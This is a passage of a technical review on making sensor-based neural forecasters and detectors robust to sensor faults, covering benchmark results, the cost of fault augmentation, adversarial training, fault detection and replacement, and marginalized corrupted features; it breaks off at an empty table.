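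### SensorFault-Bench

Windmann and colleagues tested directly on sensor data whether protection carries over, using SensorFault-Bench, a forecasting benchmark. It has four tasks, each with hourly data from a different source, and the forecaster always receives the last 96 hours. In two tasks, it forecasts one quantity six hours ahead, either fine dust at a Beijing measuring station from 12 channels or the power of a wind turbine at Scotland's Penmanshiel wind farm from 65 channels. In the other two, it forecasts every channel for the next 96 hours, with either 7 channels from an electrical transformer (ETTh1) or 862 road sensors around San Francisco (Traffic).

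The seven fault types reserved for training are linear drift, non-linear drift, scaling, time-varying scaling, two kinds of trimming, and packet loss. In packet loss, readings go missing in bursts and the software repeats the last valid one. The table below pairs each of the eight test faults with the training fault that has the most similar formula. Offsets and noise are in standard deviations.

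| Test fault at full severity | Closest training fault |
|---|---|
| Constant offset of 0.75 | drift up to 1 |
| Signal shrunk to a quarter | trimming; scaling works in the opposite direction |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 | none |
| One spike of 7.5 | none |
| Half of the window runs five times too slowly | none |
| Half of the window runs ten times too fast, then repeats the last value | packet loss, in part |
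| Sensor frozen at its last valid reading for up to the whole window | packet loss |
| All channels frozen for up to half of the window | packet loss |

Severity also determines how many channels are faulty, from one to half of them, except for the last fault, which always affects all channels.

Windmann and colleagues trained five types of forecaster with and without fault augmentation. They scored each forecaster by its worst-fault degradation, which is the relative increase in its squared error under the test fault that raised it most on average over severities. They compared fault augmentation with other methods, including adversarial training and randomised training (which perturbs the inputs at random), neither of which used the seven training faults. The table shows the change in worst-fault degradation, averaged over three training seeds. Negative values mean less degradation.

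| Dataset | Fault augmentation | Adversarial training | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | −0.039, −0.218, +0.009 | −0.136, −0.341, −0.170 | −0.146, −0.366, −0.169 |
| Wind turbine | −0.019, +0.043, −0.052 | −0.059, −0.033, −0.103 | −0.036, −0.031, −0.058 |
| ETTh1 | −0.001, −0.003, −0.003 | 0.000, +0.002, −0.001 | −0.004, +0.002, −0.003 |
| Traffic | −0.025, −0.009, −0.043 | +0.023, +0.023, +0.009 | +0.011, +0.012, −0.002 |

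Most of this pattern fits the similarity account. On the Beijing and wind turbine data, the most common worst fault was noise, which none of the seven training faults resembles. Fault augmentation had no reliable effect on these data, but adversarial and randomised training, which make small changes to many readings as noise does, reduced degradation with every seed. On Traffic, the worst fault for all five forecasters in the first training run was the gap in all channels. Packet loss, one of the training faults, resembles such a gap. Fault augmentation helped with every seed, while adversarial training made degradation slightly worse.

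ETTh1 does not fit this pattern. Its worst faults were also frozen sensors and gaps, which resemble packet loss, yet fault augmentation changed almost nothing. The forecasters had room to improve, because their worst faults raised the squared error by an average of 20 per cent. Evidently, a fault's resemblance to a training fault was not enough for protection to carry over. The datasets also differ in the number of channels, the forecast horizon and the number of targets, so something other than fault resemblance may explain the contrast between Traffic and the single-target tasks.

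The consistent gain on Traffic is also small. With the first seed, the five forecasters had an average degradation of 1.34, so a reduction of 0.025 removed about 7 per cent of the excess error. That reduction came from one forecaster, PatchTST, whose degradation fell from 1.68 to 1.50, while the average for the other four rose by 0.012. The benefit was not consistent in absolute terms, because the mean squared error under the worst fault fell by 0.026 and 0.030 with two seeds but rose by 0.003 with the third.

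By comparison, adversarial training removed about 36 per cent of the excess error on the Beijing data with the first seed and barely raised the clean error. Randomised training reduced degradation by a similar amount, but it raised the clean error by about 8 per cent, which lowers the ratio without adding protection. The error under the worst fault therefore fell less than half as much as with adversarial training. Whether the gains against noise count as carry-over is debatable. Neither method simulated the benchmark's noise fault, but a random perturbation of the readings is a kind of noise.

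### One unstable forecaster

PatchTST is also why fault augmentation seemed to change from helpful to harmful on the Beijing data. Without augmentation, PatchTST's worst-fault degradation was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 with the first, second and third seeds. Augmentation reduced the 3.46 to 2.45, which accounts for most of the large average gain with the second seed, but it made PatchTST worse by 0.161 with the third. The other four forecasters together improved slightly with every seed, by 0.033, 0.018 and 0.029. On the wind turbine data, the instability involved both PatchTST, which worsened by 0.205 with the second seed, and TSMixer, which improved by 0.309 with the third.

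Windmann and colleagues looked into the extreme value. For each forecaster, they had tried up to 40 combinations of settings, such as network size and the optimiser's step size, and chosen the one with the lowest error on clean validation data. Fourteen versions of PatchTST came within 3 per cent of the best. Ten of them had an average degradation of 1.33 and degraded most under noise. The other four, which combined a wide network with a large step size, had an average degradation of 2.39 and degraded most under a single spike. On clean test data, the two groups were almost equally accurate, with mean squared errors of 0.336 and 0.340.

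As with the two identical sensors, but on a larger scale, clean data cannot distinguish networks that respond very differently to faults. A similarity measure based only on the faults cannot distinguish them either, because the faults are the same for both groups. Whether protection carries over therefore depends on the trained network as well as the training data, so a result from one seed or choice of settings may not hold for another.

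Fault augmentation helped more when Windmann and colleagues chose settings on faulty validation data. With the first seed, the average reduction from augmentation grew from 0.039 to 0.090 on the Beijing data, from 0.019 to 0.044 on the wind turbine data and from 0.025 to 0.065 on Traffic. But the validation data contained the same eight fault types as the test data, so the larger figures don't measure protection against unforeseen faults.

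The network's design can also reduce robustness. Some forecasting models use reversible instance normalisation, which rescales each channel by its own average and spread within the current window and undoes this at the output. Adding it raised the average worst-fault degradation on every dataset and with every seed, by between 0.26 and 0.30 on Traffic, possibly because a frozen sensor distorts the average and spread of its window, and the rescaling then passes the error on to every reading from that channel. It also improved accuracy on clean data from Traffic and ETTh1, so an engineer who tested only on clean data would have kept it.

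### Sensor dropout and weak signals

*Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, the study of earthquakes and machine vibration, makes the strongest claim that protection carries over between dissimilar faults. It claims that sensor dropout made a detector robust to noise that hides the signal. Zeroed channels do not resemble noise, and the noise affected all eight channels at once, so the detector had no clean channel to rely on. If the claim holds, training on one fault can protect against another that does not resemble it.

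The study supports it with two ablations, which are experiments that remove one ingredient at a time. The full detector has eight parallel processing branches and three output stages that do the same job. The first ablation switches off all but one branch and one output stage after training. The second trains the same design without sensor dropout. The table shows the AUC of these versions and of three simpler networks trained with dropout.

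| Network | Noise as strong as the signal | Noise about three times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector, with dropout | 0.970 | 0.899 |
| Same, one branch and one output stage | about 0.96 | 0.853 |
| Same design, without dropout | 0.808 | 0.603 |
| Simple convolutional network, with dropout | about 0.93 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network, with dropout | about 0.82 | 0.502 |
| Small attention-based network, with dropout | about 0.89 | 0.698 |

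Under the stronger noise, removing dropout lowered performance by 0.30, and switching off the duplicate parts lowered it by 0.05. The study concludes that dropout is the main cause of the robustness and the duplicate parts a minor one. The figures support that ranking within this one design. But replacing the whole design with a convolutional network while keeping dropout lowered performance by 0.39, more than removing dropout did. Dropout worked only together with something in the larger network. The study does not identify what that was, though it acknowledges that the two seem to interact.

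The ablation of the duplicate branches is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the detector had trained with all eight, with some switched off at random throughout training. That training may account for part of a single branch's robustness. Testing whether the branches matter would require training a network that never had them.

A detector could reduce the effect of noise substantially by relying evenly on all its channels. As a rough estimate, if eight channels carry the same signal with independent noise of equal strength, averaging them cuts the noise power to an eighth. Noise that was three times as powerful as the signal would then have less than half the signal's power. This is a plausible reason for dropout to help, but it doesn't explain the failure of the convolutional networks.

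Loudness is an especially likely explanation for the results on recordings from an optical fibre in a geothermal borehole, because the noise test preserves it. For each of 497 small earthquakes, the program located the event at the moment of greatest energy and took a quiet stretch of the same recording as the counterexample. In the study's own quality check, amplitude was the main difference between the two classes. If an earthquake window has a power of 4 and a quiet one has a power of 1, adding noise ten times as powerful as each window's own signal brings the totals to 44 and 11, so the earthquake window still has four times the power. Background noise with a fixed power of 40 would instead bring the totals to 44 and 41.

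The borehole results look like those of a detector that measures loudness. Its AUC was 0.893 when the noise was about three times as powerful as the signal, and 0.907 when it was ten times as powerful. A detector that recognised the shape of an earthquake should have done worse as the noise increased. The test set has only 150 windows, so the small rise is probably chance, but the lack of a decline is hard to explain otherwise. The advantage remained when the experiment was repeated with pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies, but the strength of the noise was still matched to each window.

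The result still counts as carry-over, because dropout helped against noise that the training never simulated. Whether dropout would help the detector find weak earthquakes in the field is much less certain. The three repetitions in the noise test changed only the noise, so they do not show how much the results would vary if each network were retrained. An experiment with fixed background noise and several training runs of every design, with and without dropout, could separate a real benefit from a loudness effect or a lucky run.

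## How the training burden grows with the number of fault types

Training on one simulated sensor fault sometimes protects a network against others, but not reliably enough for an engineer to simulate only that fault. A cautious engineer would therefore simulate every fault the sensors might develop. The burden this adds depends on whether the engineer stores the faulty examples or generates them during training, and on how many examples of each fault the network needs.

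### Counting stored copies

Suppose an engineer has $N$ example windows and stores one corrupted copy of each for every one of $K$ fault types. Including the originals, the dataset then holds $N(1+K)$ windows. Each corrupted copy has a fault on only one channel and at one severity. Covering every combination of fault type, channel and severity, with $C$ channels and $L$ severities, takes $N(1+KCL)$ windows.

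The Monterey race-car data in MuViS-C have 120,777 training windows and 22 channels. The table shows what would happen if an engineer stored copies for the ten fault types and 20 severities that Brandt and colleagues tested.

| Stored data | Formula | Number of windows |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | $N$ | 120,777 |
| One copy per fault type | $N(1+K)$ | 1.3 million |
| One copy per type and channel | $N(1+KC)$ | 26.7 million |
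| One copy per type, channel and severity | $N(1+KCL)$ | 531.5 million |

In the last row, each original window has 4,400 corrupted variants, for a total of about 531 million. At four bytes per reading, the dataset grows from 0.2 to 935 gigabytes, and one pass through it takes 4,401 times as long. If faults can also start and stop within the window, a fault could occupy any of 210 stretches of a 20-step window, so each original would have 924,000 variants.

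Many of these copies would teach the network almost nothing new. A bias of severity 0.50 adds 1.50 to each reading, and one of severity 0.55 adds 1.65. Trimming at the lowest severity changes only readings more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. If the readings follow a bell curve, at least nine in ten of the copies trimmed at that severity would be identical to their originals.

For a linear model, most of the severities are redundant. Bias, drift and scaling all change the readings in proportion to severity, so the error of a linear estimate changes along a straight line as severity rises. The squared error at any severity in between is therefore no larger than the greater of its values on the clean window and on the copy at severity 1, so training on that one severity can replace training on 20. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network, but an engineer can still expect neighbouring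 severities to overlap heavily.

### Several faults at once

The count grows much faster if several sensors can fail together. Each channel is then either healthy or has one of $K$ faults, which gives

$$(K+1)^C-1$$

faulty patterns of type and channel, before counting severities. For the 22 Monterey channels, one fault type gives about 4.2 million patterns, and ten give about $8\times10^{22}$. The number of channels drives this explosion more than the number of fault types does, because $C$ is the exponent. If no more than two sensors fail at once, ten fault types give only 23,320 patterns.

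A network may need examples of only a tiny fraction of these possibilities. Input sensor dropout provides a test because it applies one fault type, a zeroed channel, to every combination of channels. Brandt and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training windows for validation and passed through the rest 100 times, so the network processed about 10.9 million windows. If all patterns of missing channels were equally likely, as in one of the paper's two descriptions, each came up only 2.6 times on average, and the network would have processed about 57 windows with exactly one channel missing. Yet in the test with exactly one channel missing, it had the smallest relative increase in error of all nine models.

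The network evidently learned to handle that pattern from windows in which many more channels were missing. Each of the 22 channels was at zero in about half of the windows, so training included many examples of each individual fault but few of any particular combination. If other faults behave the same way, the number of cases that training must cover is closer to $KC$, or 220 for Monterey, than to $8\times10^{22}$. Zeros may be an easy case, however, because a zeroed channel adds no wrong information that could compound the errors from another channel.

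### Drawing faults during training

The main objection to all these counts is that nobody has to store the copies. On-the-fly augmentation keeps the dataset at $N$ windows and the number of updates per pass unchanged. Adding an eleventh fault type means adding a formula to the program.

Corrupting the data takes almost no time. In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt and colleagues used a network with four layers of 512 units. It performs about 250 million multiplications to process one window of 20 time steps, whereas adding a bias to one channel takes 20 additions. In MuViS-C, training with input sensor dropout used the same optimiser settings and 100 passes as ordinary training, even though dropout could draw millions of patterns.

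But a fixed number of updates has to cover more kinds of data as the list of faults grows. If healthy windows and the $K$ fault types are equally likely, each makes up $1/(K+1)$ of the training windows. To give every fault type as many windows as clean training gives to healthy data, an engineer has to multiply the number of passes by $K+1$. For the Monterey data, this works out as follows.

| Fault types | Share of each | Windows per fault type in 100 passes | Passes for equal exposure |
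|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 5.4 million | 200 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.7 million | 400 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1.0 million | 1,100 |

The network then processes as many windows as it would in 100 passes through a stored dataset containing one copy for each fault type. On-the-fly augmentation removes the need to store these copies, but it avoids the extra training time only if the network can learn each fault from fewer examples.

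A smaller share can still be a large number of examples. With ten fault types and only 100 passes, each combination of type, channel and severity would come up about 2,200 times, each time on a different draw of the original windows. Whether that is enough has to be tested, and the answer may differ between a bias that the network can recognise easily and a drift that resembles a real change.

### Whether equal exposure is necessary

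Carry-over reduces the exposure that each fault needs. As a simple model, suppose that a window with one fault is worth a fraction $a$ of a window with another. If the program divides its faulty windows equally among $K$ types, the training needed to protect against all of them, compared with the training needed for one, is

$$\frac{K}{1+a(K-1)}$$

| Value of $a$ | 10 fault types | 100 fault types |
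|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (faults interfere) | 18 times | impossible |
| 0 (no carry-over) | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 (full carry-over) | 1 time | 1 time |

For any positive $a$, the training burden never exceeds $1/a$, however long the list of faults, so even weak carry-over would stop the burden from growing in proportion to the number of faults. Carry-over varies between real faults. In MuViS-C, pretraining that included offsets reduced the error under drift, whereas training on sensor dropout did not reduce the error under noise. If faults fall into groups like this, the burden should depend mainly on the number of groups. Adding non-linear drift to a list that already has bias and linear drift would then require little extra training, but adding noise could require a lot.

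In the image experiment by Mintun and colleagues, a very small share of impulse noise in training was also enough, but the mixture had only two components, so we can infer little from it about training on ten fault types.

To measure the cost of a longer list, an experiment has to vary the number of fault types while keeping the amount of training the same. *From Faults to Features* contains one that comes close. Brandt and colleagues pretrained networks with one, two or three kinds of simulated fault, apparently with the same settings each time, including 600 passes and batches of 4,096 windows. A network with one kind of fault saw it in all 4,096 windows, and a network with three kinds saw each in about 1,365. (The 600 passes, against 50 for the network without pretraining, are the price of the pretraining itself, since the network with one kind of fault needed them too.)

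Offsets still helped against bias and scaling when their share was cut to a third. But protection against a zeroed channel was weaker than with zeros alone, perhaps because the share of zeros was smaller or because the other two faults interfered. Training the three-fault network for longer would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

In SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues compared training on seven fault families with training on none, so their main results don't show the effect of adding an eighth. A clearer test would train networks on one, three and ten faults with the same number of updates and compare their errors on a fault that all of them had seen, then repeat the training with the updates increased in proportion to $K+1$. If the gap in error closed, the networks trained on more faults had needed more exposure to each one. If it remained,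 the cause was probably conflict between the faults or a network too small to handle them all.

### What theory says about the number of copies

Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, proved how many artificial examples an engineer has to add to guarantee that every two-class classifier that fits all the data has a positive margin. The margin is the distance from the classifier's decision boundary to the nearest original training example, so an original example can change by less than the margin without the classifier changing its class.

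The table gives their results for $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each. The last column uses the size of the Monterey data ($n=120{,}777$ and $d=20\times22=440$) only to show the scale. The Monterey task is to estimate a number, which these theorems do not cover.

| Case | Artificial examples | At Monterey's size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, ideally placed examples | $d+1$ are necessary and can be enough | 441 |
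| Linear classifier, examples close to the originals | some datasets need at least $n$ | 120,777 |
| Certain non-linear classifiers, examples close to the originals | $n(d+1)$ are enough, and some datasets need about as many | 53 million |
| Linear classifier, random noise of a well-chosen strength | a multiple of $nd^2$ is enough for a large margin | 23 billion times a constant |

The ideal placement in the first row requires the engineer to know the best decision boundary, and an engineer who already knew it would not need augmentation. The second row is closer to fault augmentation, which alters existing windows. In its proof, the examples of one class lie along a curve. If the engineer leaves out the copies of even one example, a line can touch the curve at that example and separate the classes perfectly with a margin of zero.

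With random noise, the strength matters as much as the number of copies. Rajput and colleagues showed that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the guaranteed margin is no larger than

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m+2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

where $r$ is the size of the noise and $m$ is the number of noisy copies. For $d=440$, fewer than about $4\times10^{22}$ copies would leave at least a 95 per cent chance that the guaranteed margin is below half the noise size. An engineer who wants protection against disturbances of a certain size should therefore not train on random noise of just that size. Stronger noise gives the same margin with far fewer copies, until it becomes so strong that the two classes overlap.

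None of these formulas includes the number of fault types. They depend on the number of examples and input values. The guarantees protect against a small change in any direction, including changes that no sensor fault would produce. They also cover the worst classifier that fits the data, while an optimiser may find a much better one. The theorems show why a guarantee can require an enormous number of copies, but not whether each new fault type needs its own data.

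### Adversarial training and the cost of searching

Adversarial training takes more computation per window because the program has to search for a harmful disturbance. In each step of the search, it runs the window through the network and calculates which small change would increase the error most. In MuViS-C, Brandt and colleagues let their tuning program choose 7 or 20 steps and apply the search to a quarter or half of each batch. If a search step takes as long as an ordinary training step, training takes between 2.75 and 11 times as long as usual. This multiple does not depend on the number of fault types, because the method searches for one general kind of disturbance instead of simulating specific faults.

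Training time grows with the number of fault types when the program searches separately for harmful examples of each type. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained image classifiers against several kinds of attack at once. For each image, their program calculated one altered version per attack, then trained the network on either all of them or only the most harmful one. With $K$ attacks, both strategies take about $K$ times as long as training against one, and Tramèr and Boneh described reducing this time as an open problem.

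Their result applies only partly to sensor faults. Simulating a bias requires no search, so a program that draws one random fault per window avoids the $K$-fold increase in computation. But training on all the altered versions also tests what happens when the network sees as many examples of each attack per pass as it would if it trained on that attack alone. The table compares such networks with pairs of specialised networks, each tested on its own attack. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the two attacks.

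| Images | Attacks | Two specialised networks | One network trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | small changes to all pixels; rotation and shift | 93.0 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | small changes to all pixels; changes with a limited total size | 68.6 | 62.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | small changes to all pixels; rotation and shift | 76.8 | 73.0 |

Even with full exposure to both disturbances, one network was less accurate than two separate networks each trained on one. Part of the burden of covering several disturbances is therefore lost accuracy, which longer training may not recover.

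Tramèr and Boneh also proved that resisting two attacks at once can be impossible. Their example has one strong reading, which usually shows the correct class as $+1$ or $-1$, and many weak readings that each tend slightly towards it. For example, 100 weak readings might average 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, with random errors of standard deviation 1. One attack may shift every reading by 0.4, which is enough to reverse the weak readings' averages but too little to flip the strong one. The other attack may change the readings by 2 in total, which is enough to flip the strong reading but only shifts the sum of the weak ones from about 20 to 18. Whether a classifier relies on the strong reading or the weak ones, its average error over the two attacks is at least 50 per cent.

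No amount of training data changes that result, but the proof assumes an attacker who knows the correct answer and always pushes the readings away from it. A drifting thermometer's readings shift in the same direction whatever the correct answer is, so the proof does not show that any two sensor faults are incompatible.

Another of their experiments is relevant to simultaneous faults. They trained networks on two separate attacks and tested them on mixtures in which each attack was weaker than in training. For rotated and shifted digits with small changes to all pixels, accuracy fell from 83.8 per cent under the worse single attack to 62.6 under the worst mixture. For the same pair of attacks on photographs, it fell from 65.7 to 56.0, and for the two kinds of pixel change, only from 61.1 to 58.0. Training on single attacks therefore protected against some combinations much better than others.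 For sensors, *From Faults to Features* reports that its pretraining also improved performance under simultaneous faults, although a typical training window had only about one faulty channel.

### Conflicting gradients and network size

One reason for such losses is that two faults can require opposite changes to the same weight. The gradient of the error lists how much the error would change if each weight increased slightly, and the optimiser moves the weights against the gradient to reduce the error. If the gradients for two faults point in opposing directions, a step that reduces the error under one fault increases it under the other.

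The earlier example of two identical sensors produces this conflict. Suppose a linear model gives each sensor a weight of 0.5 and the signal has variance 1. When sensor 2 is dead, the estimate is half of what it should be, so the first weight should rise. When sensor 1 has a random bias of $+1$ or $-1$, the same weight should fall. The slopes of the squared error with respect to that weight are $-1$ and $+1$, so they cancel if the two faults make up equal shares of the training data. More training then leaves the squared error at 0.25 under each fault.

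A more flexible network can resolve this conflict by averaging only the nonzero readings, which removes the error with a dead sensor and leaves the error under bias at 0.25. Covering more faults may require a larger network to learn the additional rules. In *From Faults to Features*, larger networks tended to be more robust across the fault types, but doubling the width of a network like TST roughly quadruples the multiplications in each layer.

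Making a network larger does not ensure that it learns the right rules. When Tramèr and Boneh rotated photographs, black pixels filled the empty corners. A simple program could check for black corners and pass each image to the network trained on that type of attack, which would achieve the two networks' average accuracy of 76.8 per cent. A single network trained on both attacks reached only 73.0 per cent. It had enough capacity to classify all its training images correctly, so Tramèr and Boneh suspect that it memorised examples because it could not learn features that resist both attacks.

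It is unclear how often simulated sensor faults conflict in this way. Brandt and colleagues mention interference between the gradients of their three pretraining tasks as a possible problem and suggest methods from multi-task learning to reduce it, but they did not measure it. An engineer could measure it with little extra computation by calculating the gradient for each fault separately at several points during training and checking which pairs oppose each other. If two faults consistently conflict, that would be a reason to change the network or drop one of them before running more passes.

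### Tuning and testing

Each fault type also adds its own settings, such as probability, maximum severity and duration. If an engineer tries three values for each of two settings, one fault has 9 combinations and ten faults together have about 3.5 billion. In practice, researchers limit the search. Windmann and colleagues limited every method to 40 combinations of settings and 200 passes for each, so fault augmentation with seven fault families got no more tuning than methods with far fewer settings.

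Even a limited search can take longer than the final training. For adversarial training in MuViS-C, Brandt and colleagues ran 50 trials per dataset, each on a tenth of the training data. If each trial made the usual number of passes over its data, the search took about as long as five full training runs. Input sensor dropout needed no search. The final training and testing of all nine models on all nine datasets took about 155 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and they report that tuning and preliminary experiments required considerably more.

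Testing is the part of the work that most clearly grows with the number of fault types. A full test of one network on the Monterey data covers 4,400 combinations of fault, channel and severity, each on 21,357 test windows, for a total of 94 million predictions. Training for 100 passes processes 10.9 million windows. Even if each of those takes three times as much calculation as a prediction, because the program also calculates the gradient, the test takes almost three times as much calculation as the training. On the chemical plant data, with 33 channels and 470,500 test windows, it takes nearly 50 times as much.

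Testing takes far fewer predictions with random sampling. Windmann and colleagues picked a severity at random for each test window instead of running every window at every severity. If the channel is also picked at random, testing ten fault types on the Monterey data takes about 214,000 predictions instead of 94 million. The average error is still reliable, but each channel gets only about 970 windows per fault type, spread over all severities, so a rare combination that ruins the estimate is easier to miss.

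The engineer has to run these tests even if protection carries over perfectly, because only a test on the new fault can confirm that it did. Each retrained network needs its own test. Someone also has to write a realistic formula for every fault and choose severities that match the actual sensor. The benchmarks avoid most of that work by using one severity scale for all sensors, but Windmann and colleagues warn that equal severity on this scale need not mean equal physical error. To set the scale for a particular machine, the engineer would need recorded faults, which are scarce.

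## Ways to cover many faults without training on each

A network doesn't need to train on examples of a drifting thermometer if other software detects the drift and replaces the readings with values the network can handle. The detector, rather than the network, then has to deal with the many possible faults. An engineer can also keep the faults in training but replace the random sampling with a formula or a search for the worst disturbance. Some models are also inherently less fragile.

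### Detecting a fault and replacing the channel

Most detectors predict what a sensor should read and check the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted readings. For example, the two thermometers on a motor have random errors with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 degrees, so the difference between their readings normally has a standard deviation of 0.32 degrees. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 0.95 degrees, will almost always detect a bias of 3 degrees.

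A bias of 0.5 degrees on the precise thermometer triggers the detector in only about 8 per cent of readings, although the bias moves the estimate by nearly five times the usual error. Averaging the difference over 16 readings lowers the alarm limit to 0.24 degrees. The detector then catches this bias almost every time, but 16 readings late.

Two thermometers cannot reveal which of them is wrong. With three, a fault in the first disturbs its difference from the second and from the third, but not the difference between those two. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) describes this as the standard logic of model-based diagnosis, in which each fault leaves its own signature across the residuals. (A digital twin is a software model that runs alongside a physical system and imitates it.)

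Neural networks can learn the relations between sensors from data. The survey *Digital Twin AI* (2026) lists a recurrent graph-convolutional design for large sensor networks that detects a fault, isolates the faulty sensor and accommodates the fault by supplying a substitute reading. The graph links related sensors, and the recurrent part carries information forward from earlier readings.

The oilfield study uses decision trees to estimate the probabilities that a reading deviates because of sensor degradation, weather or a deliberate attack. The response then depends on how serious each mistake would be. The cause matters because a deviation caused by weather reflects a real change, and software that replaced the reading would remove that change from the data.

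The simplest way for the software to replace faulty readings is with the mean, which turns a bias, a drift or a stuck value into the one fault that input sensor dropout simulates. A reconstruction from the other channels is usually closer to the true value, but it adds no information to what those channels already supply. It mainly helps a network trained without sensor dropout, because the input still looks normal. If the software mistakenly reconstructs healthy channels from the faulty one, it spreads the error to them.

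A forecast from the sensor's own past readings adds information. *Fault-Tolerant IoT System Using Software-Based "Digital Twin"* (2025) proposes using three copies of each sensor, taking a majority vote among them, and backing up each copy with a forecasting program. When one copy fails, its forecast replaces its reading in the vote, so the system can still outvote a brief fault in one of the other two. However, the forecast gets less reliable the longer the copy is out.

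Some faults leave no residual. Suppose the readings $z$ depend on the machine's state $x$ through $z=Hx$, plus noise. If a fault adds $Hc$ for some $c$, the readings become $H(x+c)$, which is what healthy sensors would report in the state $x+c$. This can happen when two thermometers both read 2 degrees too high. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* discusses such faults as a way for an attacker to evade detection, but a shared power supply or identical ageing could cause them by accident.

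### What missed faults and false alarms cost

The MuViS-C results show that the benefit of replacing faulty channels depends on the model. For the ordinary TST, relative degradation averages 1.716 over the ten fault types and 1.718 under mean replacement, so a perfect detector that replaced every faulty channel would bring no benefit on average. For XGBoost, one of the two tree ensembles, replacement would increase the average from 1.281 to 1.358. These averages include many weak faults, for which replacement does more harm than good because it discards the true signal that the channel still carries.

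With input sensor dropout, losing a channel does little harm (relative degradation is 1.034), so replacement is nearly always worthwhile. The table gives Brandt and colleagues' figures for average error under faults, in each dataset's own units. The middle column shows the error if the detector misses every fault, and the last column shows the error if it catches every one.

| Dataset | Ordinary TST, no detector | Dropout, all faults missed | Dropout, all faults caught |
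|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing PM10 | 106.2 | 108.6 | 97.1 |
| Beijing PM2.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 67.9 |
| Battery charge | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Heart rate | 12.5 | 15.3 | 13.2 |
| Chemical plant | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tyre temperature | 8.2 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Race car, Monterey 2013 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Race car, Targa 2013 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Race car, Targa 2014 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

On seven of the nine datasets, a network with dropout and a perfect detector clearly beats the ordinary network. But if the detector misses every fault, the network with dropout usually does worse than the ordinary one. The detector has to catch about a fifth of the faults on the PM10 data, and more than half on the battery data, before the combination has the lower error. On the heart rate data, even a perfect detector isn't enough, because dropout raised the error on clean data so much.

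False alarms also reduce accuracy, and they matter more when faults are rarer. On heart rate, replacing a healthy channel raises the error of the network with dropout by about 1.2 beats per minute, and catching a real fault lowers it by about 2.1. If one window in a thousand has a fault, a detector that catches every fault lowers the average error by 0.002 beats per minute, but false alarms in 1 per cent of healthy windows raise it by 0.012. Such a detector increases the average error overall, although it may still be worth using if a single very wrong estimate is dangerous.

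On tyre temperature, a false alarm does not increase the error of the network trained with dropout, because its error with a replaced channel is as low as its clean error. The ordinary TST's error would rise from 3.8 to 9.0. Dropout training therefore lets the engineer set a lower alarm limit and catch smaller faults. Having many channels is a reason to set the limit higher, because false alarms become more frequent. If each of 33 channels has an independent false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 28 per cent of windows contain at least one false alarm.

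These averages also don't show how an error affects what the machine does next. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) argues that a small error near a control threshold can have disproportionate consequences. If the heating switches on below 20 degrees, a reading that is 0.3 degrees too high keeps it off when the room is at 19.8 degrees, whereas an error of 2 degrees makes no difference when the room is at 10. A detector tuned only to find large deviations would miss the 0.3-degree error, even though it is the one that changes whether the heating runs.

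### Averaging over corruptions with a formula

Each corrupted copy is a sample from the engineer's fault distribution, and training on many copies approximates training on the average loss over that distribution. For some models, a formula gives this average directly. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014) calls this method marginalized corrupted features. With $N$ examples and $M$ copies of each, the computation needed to train on copies grows with $N\times M$. With the formula, it grows only with $N$, and the result is the same as training on infinitely many copies.

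The expected loss for zeroed readings in a linear model was one such formula. For any corruption, if $\mu$ is the mean of the corrupted input $\tilde x$ and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, a linear model with weights $w$ has the expected squared error

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(w^\top\tilde x-y)^2\bigr]=(w^\top\mu-y)^2+w^\top\Sigma w$$

The formula depends only on the corruption's mean and covariance, so it is exact for any fault for which the engineer can calculate both. Solving one system of linear equations then gives the best weights. The heart-rate task has 3,072 readings per window, so the calculation needs one 3,072-by-3,072 matrix of averages, however many faults are on the list. An eleventh fault type adds a term to that matrix but doesn't change its size.

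The formula also shows what the model must do to handle each fault. Suppose a fault hits one channel with probability $q$, never at the same time as another, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The fault then adds a penalty to the clean squared error. In this penalty, $w_t$ is the weight on the channel's reading at step $t$.

| Simulated fault | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Bias of size $b$ | $q\,b^2\bigl(\sum_t w_t\bigr)^2$ |
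| Linear drift from 0 to $b$ | $q\,b^2\bigl(\sum_t w_t\frac{t}{T-1}\bigr)^2$ |
| Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ | $q\,\sigma^2\sum_t w_t^2$ |

A model that uses only the change between two neighbouring readings has weights of 1 and −1. Its penalty is zero for bias and almost zero for drift, but its noise penalty is twice that of a model with a single weight of 1. So in a linear model, protecting against bias can also protect against drift while making noise more harmful. This agrees with MuViS-C, where fault pretraining reduced the error under drift but not under noise, though the cause may be different in a deep network.

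With other losses, the average is harder to calculate. The exponential loss, $e^{-y\,w^\top x}$, is used for sorting examples into two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$. If faults strike the inputs independently, its average is a product with one factor per input. When each input is zeroed with probability $p_0$, for example, the factor for input $j$ is

$$p_0+(1-p_0)\,e^{-y\,w_jx_j}$$

The table summarises how far the method reaches, according to van der Maaten and colleagues.

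| Model and loss | Corruptions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
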